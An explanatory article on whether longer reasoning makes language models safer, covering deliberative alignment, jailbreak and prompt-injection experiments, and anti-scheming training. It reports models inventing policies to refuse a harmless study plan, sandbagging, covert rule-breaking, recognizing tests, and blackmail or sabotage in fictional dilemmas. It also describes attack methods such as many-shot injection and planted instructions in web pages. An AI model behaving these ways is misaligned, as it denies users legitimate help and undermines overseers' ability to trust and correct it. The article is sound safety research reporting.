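# Whether longer reasoning makes language models behave more safely

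## What it means to reason longer and to behave more safely

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model uses all the text so far to compute how likely every possible token is to come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write a chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Companies usually call this process "thinking". OpenAI's o1 made such models popular in 2024. Longer traces have made models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether they also make models safer, meaning more likely to refuse harmful requests, resist attempts to trick them and behave well when nobody is directing them.

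*Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives an example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In the reasoning trace, the model names Euclid's algorithm, works through three divisions and gets 21, and then begins its answer. Writing the steps down matters because the model computes each new token from the text already there. It can use the remainder 147 in a later division because it wrote that number down earlier. OpenAI says that a trace on real tasks may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

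Users often cannot read a model's reasoning trace. OpenAI bills for the trace's tokens but does not return them, and Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to run, so the whole trace is visible. Outsiders who want to study raw traces therefore have to use open models like these.

### Where long traces come from

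DeepSeek also described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) how it got its models to reason at length. It started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The questions came from mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can check the result. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, each with a trace and an answer. An attempt earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*), plus a reward for putting the trace and the answer in the right places.

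The training algorithm then scored each attempt against its siblings:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Without the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the text in the right attempts, including their reasoning traces, and lowers it for the wrong ones.

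Although this reward did not depend on length, the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens as the model began checking its work and trying other approaches. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The reward didn't measure harm, either. DeepSeek added a safety reward later, when it turned this first model's recipe into the released DeepSeek-R1. It trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used that model to score the reasoning trace and answer together. But it used such preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. Other developers target the trace directly, as in deliberative alignment, which trains a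 model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. Reasoning models can therefore differ greatly in how they were trained to handle dangerous requests.

### One long chain, or many answers

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. The two basic ways to increase it are sequential scaling, where later steps build on earlier ones, and parallel scaling, where the model produces many separate answers and a rule, such as a majority vote, picks one (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*).

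Voting over many answers and reasoning in a longer chain do not substitute for each other. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-AI found that voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning trace, from 9.3% to only 13.4%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% with a single chain. Voting helps little when the model cannot go back and correct a mistake in any of its answers. Voting over R1's long chains raised its score to 86.7%. The dispute about safety is mostly about the single chain, so "longer reasoning" means a longer chain from here on.

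### Turning the dial

The coarsest way to control how long a model reasons is to turn reasoning off. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in Claude models through the ordinary setting. For open models such as DeepSeek-R1, they inserted an empty reasoning trace, so that the model went straight to its answer. A token budget gives finer control. In a Google Cloud example, a developer allows Gemini 3.5 Flash 1,024 tokens of thinking, and a budget of 0 turns thinking off.

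Many companies now offer effort levels instead. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though different models accept different parts of it. Effort levels are looser than budgets. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance": the model still decides, for each request, whether to think and for how long, and at low effort it may write no trace for a simple question. Effort also affects how much work goes into the rest of the response, so a test that compares low with high effort may be changing more than the trace. The option to turn thinking off is also disappearing from the strongest models. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 allows it, so outside testers can only vary the effort level on those models.

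*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a more exact tool for researchers who can run a model themselves. To shorten a reasoning trace, the software inserts the marker that ends it once the model reaches the limit, so the model has to answer based on its reasoning so far. To lengthen a trace, the software blocks that marker when the model is about to produce it and appends the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to finish. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

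The method raised their model's score on the AIME from 50% to 57%. The gain levelled off by about the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end of the trace too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) have since used the method in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* to test whether longer traces help several open models resist attacks.

The simpler method of checking whether a model's longer traces end badly, without controlling their length, can mislead because harder prompts lead to longer traces. DeepSeek-AI reports fewer than 100 tokens for a question like 1 + 1, under 7,000 for the simpler contest problems and over 18,000 for the hardest. Muennighoff and colleagues used trace length as a measure of difficulty when they chose their training questions. If blunt requests for a bomb recipe led to short traces and firm refusals, while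 ambiguous questions about chemistry led to long traces and many wrong decisions, long traces would be associated with unsafe answers even if length had no effect.

Comparing runs on the same prompt removes much of this. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to every question and ranked them by length, so the shortest and longest groups contained the same questions. Even then, a run can be long because it went wrong. On logic puzzles, the longest traces were full of second-guessing, and it is hard to tell whether the length caused the confusion or resulted from it. Imposing a length can also give different results from letting it vary naturally. On a trivial counting question padded with five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest natural traces to 30% in its longest, but there was no such fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

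Forcing a model to reason for a set length gives better evidence about cause, since the experimenter chooses the length, but it produces a trace the model would not have written. A cut may land in the middle of an argument, and adding "Wait" encourages doubt as well as more text. Asking for a budget in the prompt interferes less, though Gema and colleagues found only a modest link between the requested budget and the actual length.

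### Three comparisons under one name

Papers that report that "reasoning" helped or hurt make quite different comparisons. Some vary how much one model thinks, some switch its thinking on or off, and others compare a reasoning-trained model with the model its developer built it from.

Different ways of comparing reasoning lengths can give different answers about safety, even for the same model. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes on two sets of harmful prompts. On StrongREJECT, harmful answers fell almost steadily as the cap on thinking tightened from 1,024 tokens to single digits, and were fewest with thinking off. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts are more adaptive attacks, harmful answers stayed common from 1,024 tokens down to 32 and dropped sharply only at the very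 shortest lengths or with thinking off. Comparing 1,000 tokens with 100 on WildJailbreak would therefore suggest that thinking hardly affects safety, even though turning it off sharply reduces harmful answers.

Longer reasoning can also make models behave more safely. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments and scattered them through long inputs. Models refused more often at higher reasoning effort, but they still gave some unsafe answers.

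Comparisons between differently trained models are the hardest to interpret. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chatbot, and DeepSeek-R1 were both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base. In DeepSeek-AI's own test, V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of sensitive questions and R1 to 25.2%. When the testers added tricks to the questions, the rates rose to 36.4% and 85.9%. These figures are for the models without the company's external filter, which lowered R1's rates to 8.5% and 4.3%. The two models differ in all their later training as well as in whether they write a reasoning trace, so either could explain the gap. One way to separate the causes would be to repeat the test with R1's thinking switched off. If the unsafe answers persisted, the later training would be the more likely cause.

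### What counts as safer

In the most common test, researchers send a model harmful requests, either on their own or inside a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model break its safety rules. A jailbreak might wrap the request in a story or tell the model to play a character who has no rules. DeepSeek's testers combined their questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attacks that the model complies with. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, that the model refuses.

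Papers define compliance differently. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, ran every answer through four classifiers and counted a refusal when at least three agreed. DeepSeek-AI had GPT-4o sort answers into unsafe, safe and rejected, where a safe answer engages with the question and gives suitable warnings. Such an answer could count as compliance if the only categories were refusal and compliance, so rates from different papers are not directly comparable. DeepSeek's three categories also show that models with similar unsafe rates can differ widely in how often they refuse. On the sensitive questions, o1 was unsafe on 9.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 10.7%, but o1 rejected 50.4% and Claude 3.6%.

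A low attack success rate therefore proves little by itself. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, first with thinking off and then with thinking on. The figures below are invented.

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 30 | 10 | 160 |
| Thinking on, model more cautious | 15 | 25 | 160 |
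| Thinking on, model more discerning | 15 | 10 | 175 |
| Model that refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Thinking halves the attack success rate in both middle rows. Only the more discerning model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The cautious model refuses more of both, and at the extreme this strategy produces a model that is perfectly safe but useless because it refuses everything. The tradeoff is worse in real traffic. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then over 100,000 requests the cautious model gives 15 fewer harmful answers but wrongly refuses about 15,000 more harmless requests. That might still be worth it if the harmful requests concern nerve agents, but a test with only harmful prompts cannot reveal the wrongful refusals.

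Prompt injection needs its own measure. The user is innocent, and the attack is in material the model reads for the task, such as a web page with a hidden line telling the model to forward the user's email to a stranger. The model should ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task, so refusing the task is not a success. Testers count how often the model obeys the planted instruction.

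Models can also misbehave when no user or attacker has asked them to. Gema and colleagues, for instance, told models that a better assistant would replace them and asked whether they were content to be unplugged. A model's answer to such a question is weaker evidence of misconduct than what it does with real tools.

### Helps, harms, or changes little

One view is that longer reasoning helps by giving a model room to notice a trick or recall a rule before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how well o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks when they reasoned for longer, without training either model against those attacks. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero with more reasoning, with what they call important exceptions.

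The opposite view is that reasoning makes models less safe, because the ability that lets a model work out a proof also lets it work out an excuse for unsafe behavior. Much of the evidence for this view concerns the effects of reasoning training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after training on harmless reasoning problems, models reasoned their way past their own safety rules without any trickery by the user. Wu and colleagues also found a danger in length itself. They confirmed that longer reasoning can protect open models, but found that it consistently weakened them once the reasoning trace was accessible.

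Some researchers think reasoning changes little because the model has almost decided whether to refuse by the time the reasoning trace begins. Ri and colleagues switched thinking on and off in four open models, and between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same decision either way. Where decisions changed, each model improved on either attack success or over-refusal, but not both.

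## Training models to reason over written safety rules

In December 2024 OpenAI made a detailed case that reasoning makes models safer. It had trained o1 and its other reasoning models by deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall and apply its safety specification, the written statement of what it may and may not do. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) traced many failures of earlier models to two limits of ordinary safety training. Ordinary chatbots must respond at once, with a fixed amount of computation, however delicate the request. They are also not shown the written rules during training, so they have to infer what is allowed from large numbers of labelled examples.

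Suppose a company lets its model explain how a poison affects the body but not how to give it to someone unnoticed. A model trained only on examples might learn that the word "poison" usually comes before a refusal. It would then refuse a nursing student's question and help a murderer who avoids the word. A model trained on the rule itself, and able to reason before answering, can work out whether the rule allows a request.

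### How the training works

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained only to be helpful, with no safety data. For each prompt in a set sorted by type of danger, it puts the relevant part of the specification into the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The model then writes a reasoning trace and an answer. Because it has been given the rules, it refers to them in the trace.

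A judge model that also has the specification scores these traces and answers, and OpenAI discards the ones that score badly. The company then deletes the specification from the remaining prompts and fine-tunes the model on the resulting examples. Because the traces still refer to the deleted rules, the model has to learn the content of the rules, as well as the habit of consulting them, to reproduce the traces.

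Guan and colleagues then train the model with reinforcement learning on more safety prompts, using the same judge to score its attempts against the specification. No person writes or labels traces or answers for this training. They see this as an advantage because they expect fewer people to be qualified to label answers as models become more capable, and they would rather reserve human experts for checking the results.

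Older methods also start from written rules but use them differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, uses an AI system for much of the rating and gives it written principles to follow. OpenAI explained in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), its announcement of the method, that both older methods use the rules only to produce labels. The model learns that one answer is better than another without seeing the rule behind that judgment. A third approach, Self-REFINE, adds thinking at answer time by having a model criticize and redraft its work in preset steps, but it doesn't teach the model the rules it should check the draft against.

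### An encoded request

OpenAI's published example shows o1 handling a message in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet. In the encoded text, the user asks for the best payment method for a pornographic website, one that the police cannot trace. The user also tells the model to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message.

In the trace, o1 decodes the message letter by letter into English. It writes that running such a site may be legal but that wanting to hide from the police suggests something illegal. It then classifies the request under the policy as seeking help with wrongdoing. It briefly struggles with the formatting instructions, because following them would mean giving the advice that the policy forbids. It concludes that "The user is effectively tricking me" and refuses in one line.

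The trace let o1 write out the decoded text and compare it with a rule learned in training. But OpenAI chose the example, and a single trace cannot show that the policy check caused the refusal. The model might have refused without that check once it had decoded the part about the police.

### Results for o1 and its successors

OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with the non-reasoning GPT-4o in the safety report it published with o1. All figures below are shares of correct behavior, so higher is better.

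| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard set of harmful requests: no unsafe answer | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from real users: no unsafe answer | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful (XSTest): answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with images: no unsafe answer | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48% | 96% |
| Math tutor told by the system prompt to withhold a solution: withheld it | 33% | 95% |
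| Phrase forbidden by the system prompt: withheld when an app developer's message tried to extract it | 82% | 70% |

On the hard set, unsafe answers fell from 28.7% to 8%, and the over-refusal rate on XSTest fell slightly, from 7.6% to 6%. This pattern is consistent with a model that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and it is evidence against the view that safety training mostly increases refusals of every kind. With images, however, o1 answered twice as many harmless requests but gave slightly more unsafe answers. The tutor result is the most striking in the table, but OpenAI had separately trained o1 on examples of conflicting instructions, so deliberative alignment may explain only part of it.

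OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks using StrongREJECT and a measure called goodness@0.1. Testers combine every harmful question with every jailbreak, keep the worst tenth of the answers to each question and average their safety scores. With the 35 jailbreaks that Zaremba and colleagues used, a model's score depends on its three or four worst answers to each question. The score therefore estimates how safely a model responds to an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best. OpenAI plotted the scores for o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro against their results on XSTest, which measures whether models answer harmless requests. The o1 models improved on the best existing combination of the two.

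The gains did not keep growing with each new model. On the simpler measure of how often a model avoids an unsafe answer to StrongREJECT, OpenAI later reported 97% for both o1 and o3 and 96% for o4-mini. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports that o3-mini avoided unsafe answers to 90% of the hard requests, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. However, o3-mini answered only 88% of the XSTest questions, the same as GPT-4o and fewer than the older o1-mini, which answered 95%. GPT-4o's score on the hard set differs by almost nine points between the two reports, so small gaps may not mean much.

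Guan and colleagues also tested the stages of training separately. Fine-tuning on the filtered traces gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason through the rules, and reinforcement learning then refined that reasoning. More thinking time also improved results. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that o1 did "somewhat better" with more computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain takes a multiple of the previous computation. Zaremba and colleagues found an almost steady rise on StrongREJECT.

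Mowshowitz thought the method worked well for the narrow job of enforcing a content policy, but pointed out that people had designed the jailbreaks in these tests to beat models that do not reason about policy. Attackers who know that a model will consult its rules can target that step. He also worried about the closed loop in the training, where one model writes the examples and another grades them using the same rules. If the rules or the starting model have a flaw that the grading model cannot detect, training will entrench it, and the final human check will catch only mistakes that people can recognize.

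Removing the rules from the prompt also has a drawback, because the model then has to recall them and may invent rules that do not exist. OpenAI had GPT-4o search about 102,000 answers and their reasoning traces for signs of deception. It flagged 180, and in 91 of those the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, the model refused to write a study plan for a university application after its reasoning turned to universities' warnings about cheating with AI and concluded that writing the plan would amount to "doping". Those 91 cases were only 0.09% of the total, but a search for deception may have missed invented rules that led to ordinary refusals.

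### Rules against covert action

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, tried extending this training from refusing requests to governing what models do on their own initiative. They were concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. As a proxy for scheming, they measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Examples include secretly breaking a rule and failing a test on purpose.

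In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Balesni, Schoen and colleagues (2025) wrote a general specification against scheming and trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read it and reason about it before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments very different from the training data. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4%.

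Both versions of o3 in this comparison were reasoning models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo explained in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that the team applied the new training to the o3 and o4-mini already available to customers, which had been through a great deal of reasoning and alignment training. So o3's ability to think before acting had not been enough to prevent covert actions. They fell sharply because of what the extra training taught the model to think about.

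It is uncertain how much of the fall would persist outside a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warns that models increasingly recognize these environments as tests of their alignment. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers showed that this recognition caused models to scheme less. The fall to 0.4% might therefore be partly due to models recognizing the test. Longer traces could make this problem worse by giving a model more room to work out that it is being tested.

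Balesni and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have trained scheming out of a model should check for this. They also call for tests on unfamiliar tasks, which their 26 evaluations provide, and on models that have bad goals before the training starts.

Later training may also weaken the effect of anti-scheming training. In a comment under the LessWrong post about the study, one of its authors shared a passage that the team had cut from the paper because they lacked the time to validate the finding properly. After the anti-scheming training, o4-mini deliberately underperformed in none of 600 samples of one test. After further training on capabilities, it did so in 14 of 600, and its reasoning in those 14 never cited the specification. The authors suspected that the extra training had strengthened the model's reasoning about how it would be graded. Although 14 cases is a small number,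 developers who keep training a model after teaching it the rules would need to check that it still uses them.

### Copying the method into smaller models

Outside researchers cannot repeat OpenAI's experiment on o1, but they can apply the same method to open models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models as teachers. They gave the teachers safety policies and a large set of mostly harmful prompts, and the teachers generated reasoning traces and answers. The researchers filtered these with a safety classifier, then fine-tuned six ordinary chatbots on the remaining examples, with the policies removed. These student models had 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by the standards of commercial systems.

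The training made the students more resistant to adaptive attacks. In a test with PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting its prompt in response to refusals, the attack success rate against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 68% to 18%. The rate against a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell much less, from 88% to 68%. Larger teachers wrote safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its general ability after learning from the traces of a weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

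Many of the remaining failures occurred only some of the time. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, and a large share of the prompts that had failed on a single try got safe answers more than half the time. The unsafe answers usually included reasoning too, so the student models had learned the style of deliberation without always reaching the right decision.

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers compared each student with the original chatbot from which they had made it. They fed the same prompt and answer to both and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token:

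average divergence = (1/L) × sum over all L tokens of KL(student's probabilities ‖ original's probabilities)

The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Suppose the original model gives two possible next words a 50% chance each. A student that gives them 90% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.37, while one that gives them 55% and 45% has a divergence of 0.005. Unsafe answers had lower average divergence than safe ones, so when the student answered unsafely, it was behaving more like it had before the training.

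Comparing the internal states of the student and the original model separated safe from unsafe answers more clearly. At a given layer, each model computes a list of numbers for the last token of the answer. The researchers measured the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is close to 1 when they point in the same direction. They then used this similarity for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a rule picks one. With N = 8, they picked the answer with the lowest similarity. The table shows the average change in attack success rate compared with taking a single answer, on StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and DAN, another jailbreak collection.

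| Rule for choosing among 8 answers | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% |
| Highest confidence of the student | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% |
| Least similar to the original model (layer 12) | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% |

These changes are relative, so if 20% of StrongREJECT attacks succeeded against a student, a 35.4% fall would bring the rate to about 13%, and an 87.2% rise would bring it to about 37%. Choosing by confidence works for mathematics, where models tend to be more confident in correct answers. Here it did far worse than choosing at random, so the students must have been more confident in their unsafe responses. This may be because a trace that weighs a request against a policy contains more hesitation than a fluent set of instructions.

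The pattern held after reinforcement learning, when choosing the least similar answer cut attack success by 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0% on the three collections, while choosing by confidence more than doubled it on StrongREJECT. After the fine-tuning stage, choosing the least similar answer lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics problems and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge. It also gave almost no extra protection against PAIR, whose success rate against the 7-billion-parameter student stayed at 18%.

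Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that unsafe behavior in these students comes from the original model, and that the new training hid this behavior but did not replace it. The evidence fits that conclusion, but the unsafe answers' similarity to the original model does not prove that they came from it. The training added safety reasoning, so an answer with plenty of it would look unlike the original model regardless of where the unsafe answers came from. A control experiment gives their account some support. When they applied the same rule to ordinary instruction-tuned chatbots and their base models, attack success hardly changed, which suggests that the inconsistency is related to adding reasoning to a model that lacked it.

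The results also depend on how researchers teach the reasoning. OpenAI used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on examples of safety reasoning worked unevenly across models and datasets and noticeably damaged reasoning ability. It proposes reinforcement learning as a better method.

### Rules, cases and reasons

Deliberative alignment assumes that a model benefits from knowing the text of the rules. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption by comparing long, explicit safety codes with short ones accompanied by example cases. The long codes improved safety only inconsistently and made models less helpful. Models given simple codes with cases behaved more robustly. The researchers attribute the difference to models applying long lists of rules too rigidly.

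Anthropic extended this approach by teaching reasons for good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model has a strong goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these harmful actions 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

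The researchers then generated new transcripts with a system prompt that also told the model, for example, to think carefully about its role, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. As in OpenAI's method, they removed these extra instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the tempting option. Training on the best version cut misconduct to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large cut it to about 1%.

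Training on a much smaller dataset reduced misconduct just as much, even though the data didn't resemble the test. This dataset had 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of dilemmas, and consisted of users describing their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant advising them. The most important step in making it was the last, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left that step out, misconduct rose to 19%, almost as high as before any training.

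Training on the advice data also improved behavior on a broader audit. Training on dilemmas that resemble the test can hide a problem without solving it. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 that way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they tested a limited set of fictional scenarios and cannot rule out harmful actions in other situations.

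Extended thinking was off in all these datasets of dilemmas and advice, which is the most important detail for the dispute about longer reasoning. The visible answers contained the reasons, and there were no reasoning traces to imitate. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, rather than on conversations, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models can therefore learn to behave better from explanations without practice at thinking longer before they answer.

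### Separating training from thinking time

As with DeepSeek-V3 and R1, comparing GPT-4o with o1 cannot separate the effect of training from that of thinking. Separating them would require testing two versions of one model, one trained on the rules and one not, each with thinking on and off. OpenAI's comparison covers only two of these four combinations.

Evidence suggests that thinking by itself does little to make models safer. R1 gave more unsafe answers than V3 despite its long traces, and *Beyond SFT* found that models with a thinking switch were less safe with thinking on. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that just prompting ordinary chatbots to reason step by step helped their safety less than their general performance.

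They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to look for risks as it reasoned. At each step the model wrote several possible continuations, followed them through to complete answers and scored those for safety (S) and helpfulness (H), both from −1 to 1:

reward = S × H + 2S

A fully safe and helpful answer scores 3. A safe refusal that gives the user little, with helpfulness (H) at −0.5, scores 1.5. Detailed instructions for a crime, with safety (S) at −1 and H at 1, score −3. A dangerous answer scores lower the more helpful it is. Training uses these scores to rate the individual reasoning steps and makes the better steps more likely.

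The trained model scored 0.88 out of 1 against jailbreaks on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.73 for the best rival training method. Using extra computation to generate several candidate answers, with a separate scoring model choosing among them, raised the score to 0.94. Because the candidates were generated in parallel, this 0.06 gain does not measure the value of longer reasoning.

The anti-scheming study supports the same conclusion, since o3 could think both before and after the training that reduced its covert actions. A model still needs thinking time to decode a disguised request or compare it with a rule, but how it uses that time depends on what its developers have taught it. Mowshowitz argues that deliberation helps a well-intentioned model avoid mistakes, but if the model's aims are wrong to begin with, it "only helps it to do the wrong thing".

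## Giving a model more thinking time against attacks

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues published an OpenAI experiment that came closer to isolating the effect of thinking time. They attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much reasoning they requested. They did not train the models against these attacks, and they prompted them to be on guard only in the tests with images. Each model was the same at every level of thinking, so differences in training cannot explain a fall in successful attacks.

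Developers usually defend models through adversarial training, in which they collect attacks and train the model to withstand them. This takes a lot of computation, and developers can't anticipate every attack. Making models larger has not helped much. Extra thinking time is appealing because developers can use it without knowing what attack is coming, and can reserve it for requests where a mistake would have serious consequences.

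OpenAI had already trained the o1 models to reason about its rules, so the experiment measures how much more thinking time helps models with that training. That training may not be essential, since Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit in smaller open models from other developers.

### Attacker effort against thinking time

The researchers varied the attacker's effort separately from the thinking time. In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model giving the answer the attacker wants, and more examples count as more effort. In another attack, much like PAIR, a second language model revises its prompt after each failure, for up to 25 attempts.

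The most powerful attack requires access to the model's internals. A model converts each token into a long list of numbers, and software can search for lists that push the model towards a chosen answer, even if they match no real word. OpenAI's customers cannot run this attack, but it tests whether more thinking time helps against an unusually strong one.

### Arithmetic with planted instructions

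The clearest results come from arithmetic tests. The prompt tells the model to ignore any text between two tags and then asks a question such as 74 + 98. The attacker can write anything between the tags except the closing tag. The right answer is 172, but the attacker tries to make the model answer 42, 173 (the right answer plus one) or 1,204 (seven times the right answer), depending on the version of the test. An attack succeeds if the model's answer matches the attacker's target, so nobody has to judge whether the answer is harmful.

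Attacks succeeded more often with longer many-shot prompts. But for any given prompt length, the attack success rate tended to zero as the model thought for longer. The same happened with multiplication and with harder problems from a mathematics benchmark.

One reasoning trace shows how thinking can help. The attacker had planted 22 examples in which the answer to a multiplication problem was 42, and the real question was 66 × 53. The model noticed the pattern and considered answering 42. It then returned to the instruction to ignore the planted text, worked through the multiplication and correctly answered 3,498.

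In some versions, attacks succeeded more often as thinking time increased, then less often. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because some of the attacker's goals take work. A model can write "42" without doing any arithmetic, but it has to find the right answer before it can multiply it by seven. With very little thinking, it can't do what the attacker wants. With a bit more, it can follow the planted instruction, and with more still, it recognizes that it shouldn't. A test covering only short reasoning traces could therefore make it seem that thinking makes a model more vulnerable.

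More thinking time helped on nearly all the arithmetic tasks even when the attack targeted the model's internals, but it could not stop a strong enough attack. In one successful attack, the model noted that it should ignore the text between the tags and correctly worked out that the answer to an algebra problem was 259, but gave 42 as its final answer. The researchers had tuned the attack to produce normal reasoning followed by the wrong answer, so a model's response can be wrong even when the reasoning it shows is correct.

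### Web pages and human attackers

The researchers also tested a simple prompt injection. They gave the model a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and an instruction to reply "COMPROMISED" instead. More thinking reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. In a harder version, the model read several pages, and the last one contained the instruction. The success rate again approached zero once thinking passed a certain level, and repeating the instruction up to 256 times barely helped the attacker.

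An order to write one odd word is fairly easy to spot, though, and skilled people can write subtler orders. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more resistant, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. In a later contest with 13 models, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found attack success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The model's family and training mattered more than its general capability.

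OpenAI's evidence on ordinary jailbreaks is also strongest for fixed attacks. The almost steady rise on StrongREJECT came from 60 forbidden requests and a fixed set of jailbreaks already circulating on social media or in research papers, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails.

To test this, OpenAI had 40 red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, try to get forbidden answers from o1-preview. They attacked the model at five levels of thinking time, in random order and without knowing which level they faced, and collected 20 successful prompts at each. The researchers then tested each level on the 80 successful prompts from the other four.

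| Level of thinking | Attacks from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest thinking level roughly doubled the number of attempts an attacker needed and halved the share of borrowed attacks that succeeded. But levels 2 to 4 took about the same number of attempts to break, and the top three levels were almost equally vulnerable to borrowed attacks. With 80 attacks, chance alone would typically move each percentage by four or five points, so the small differences mean little.

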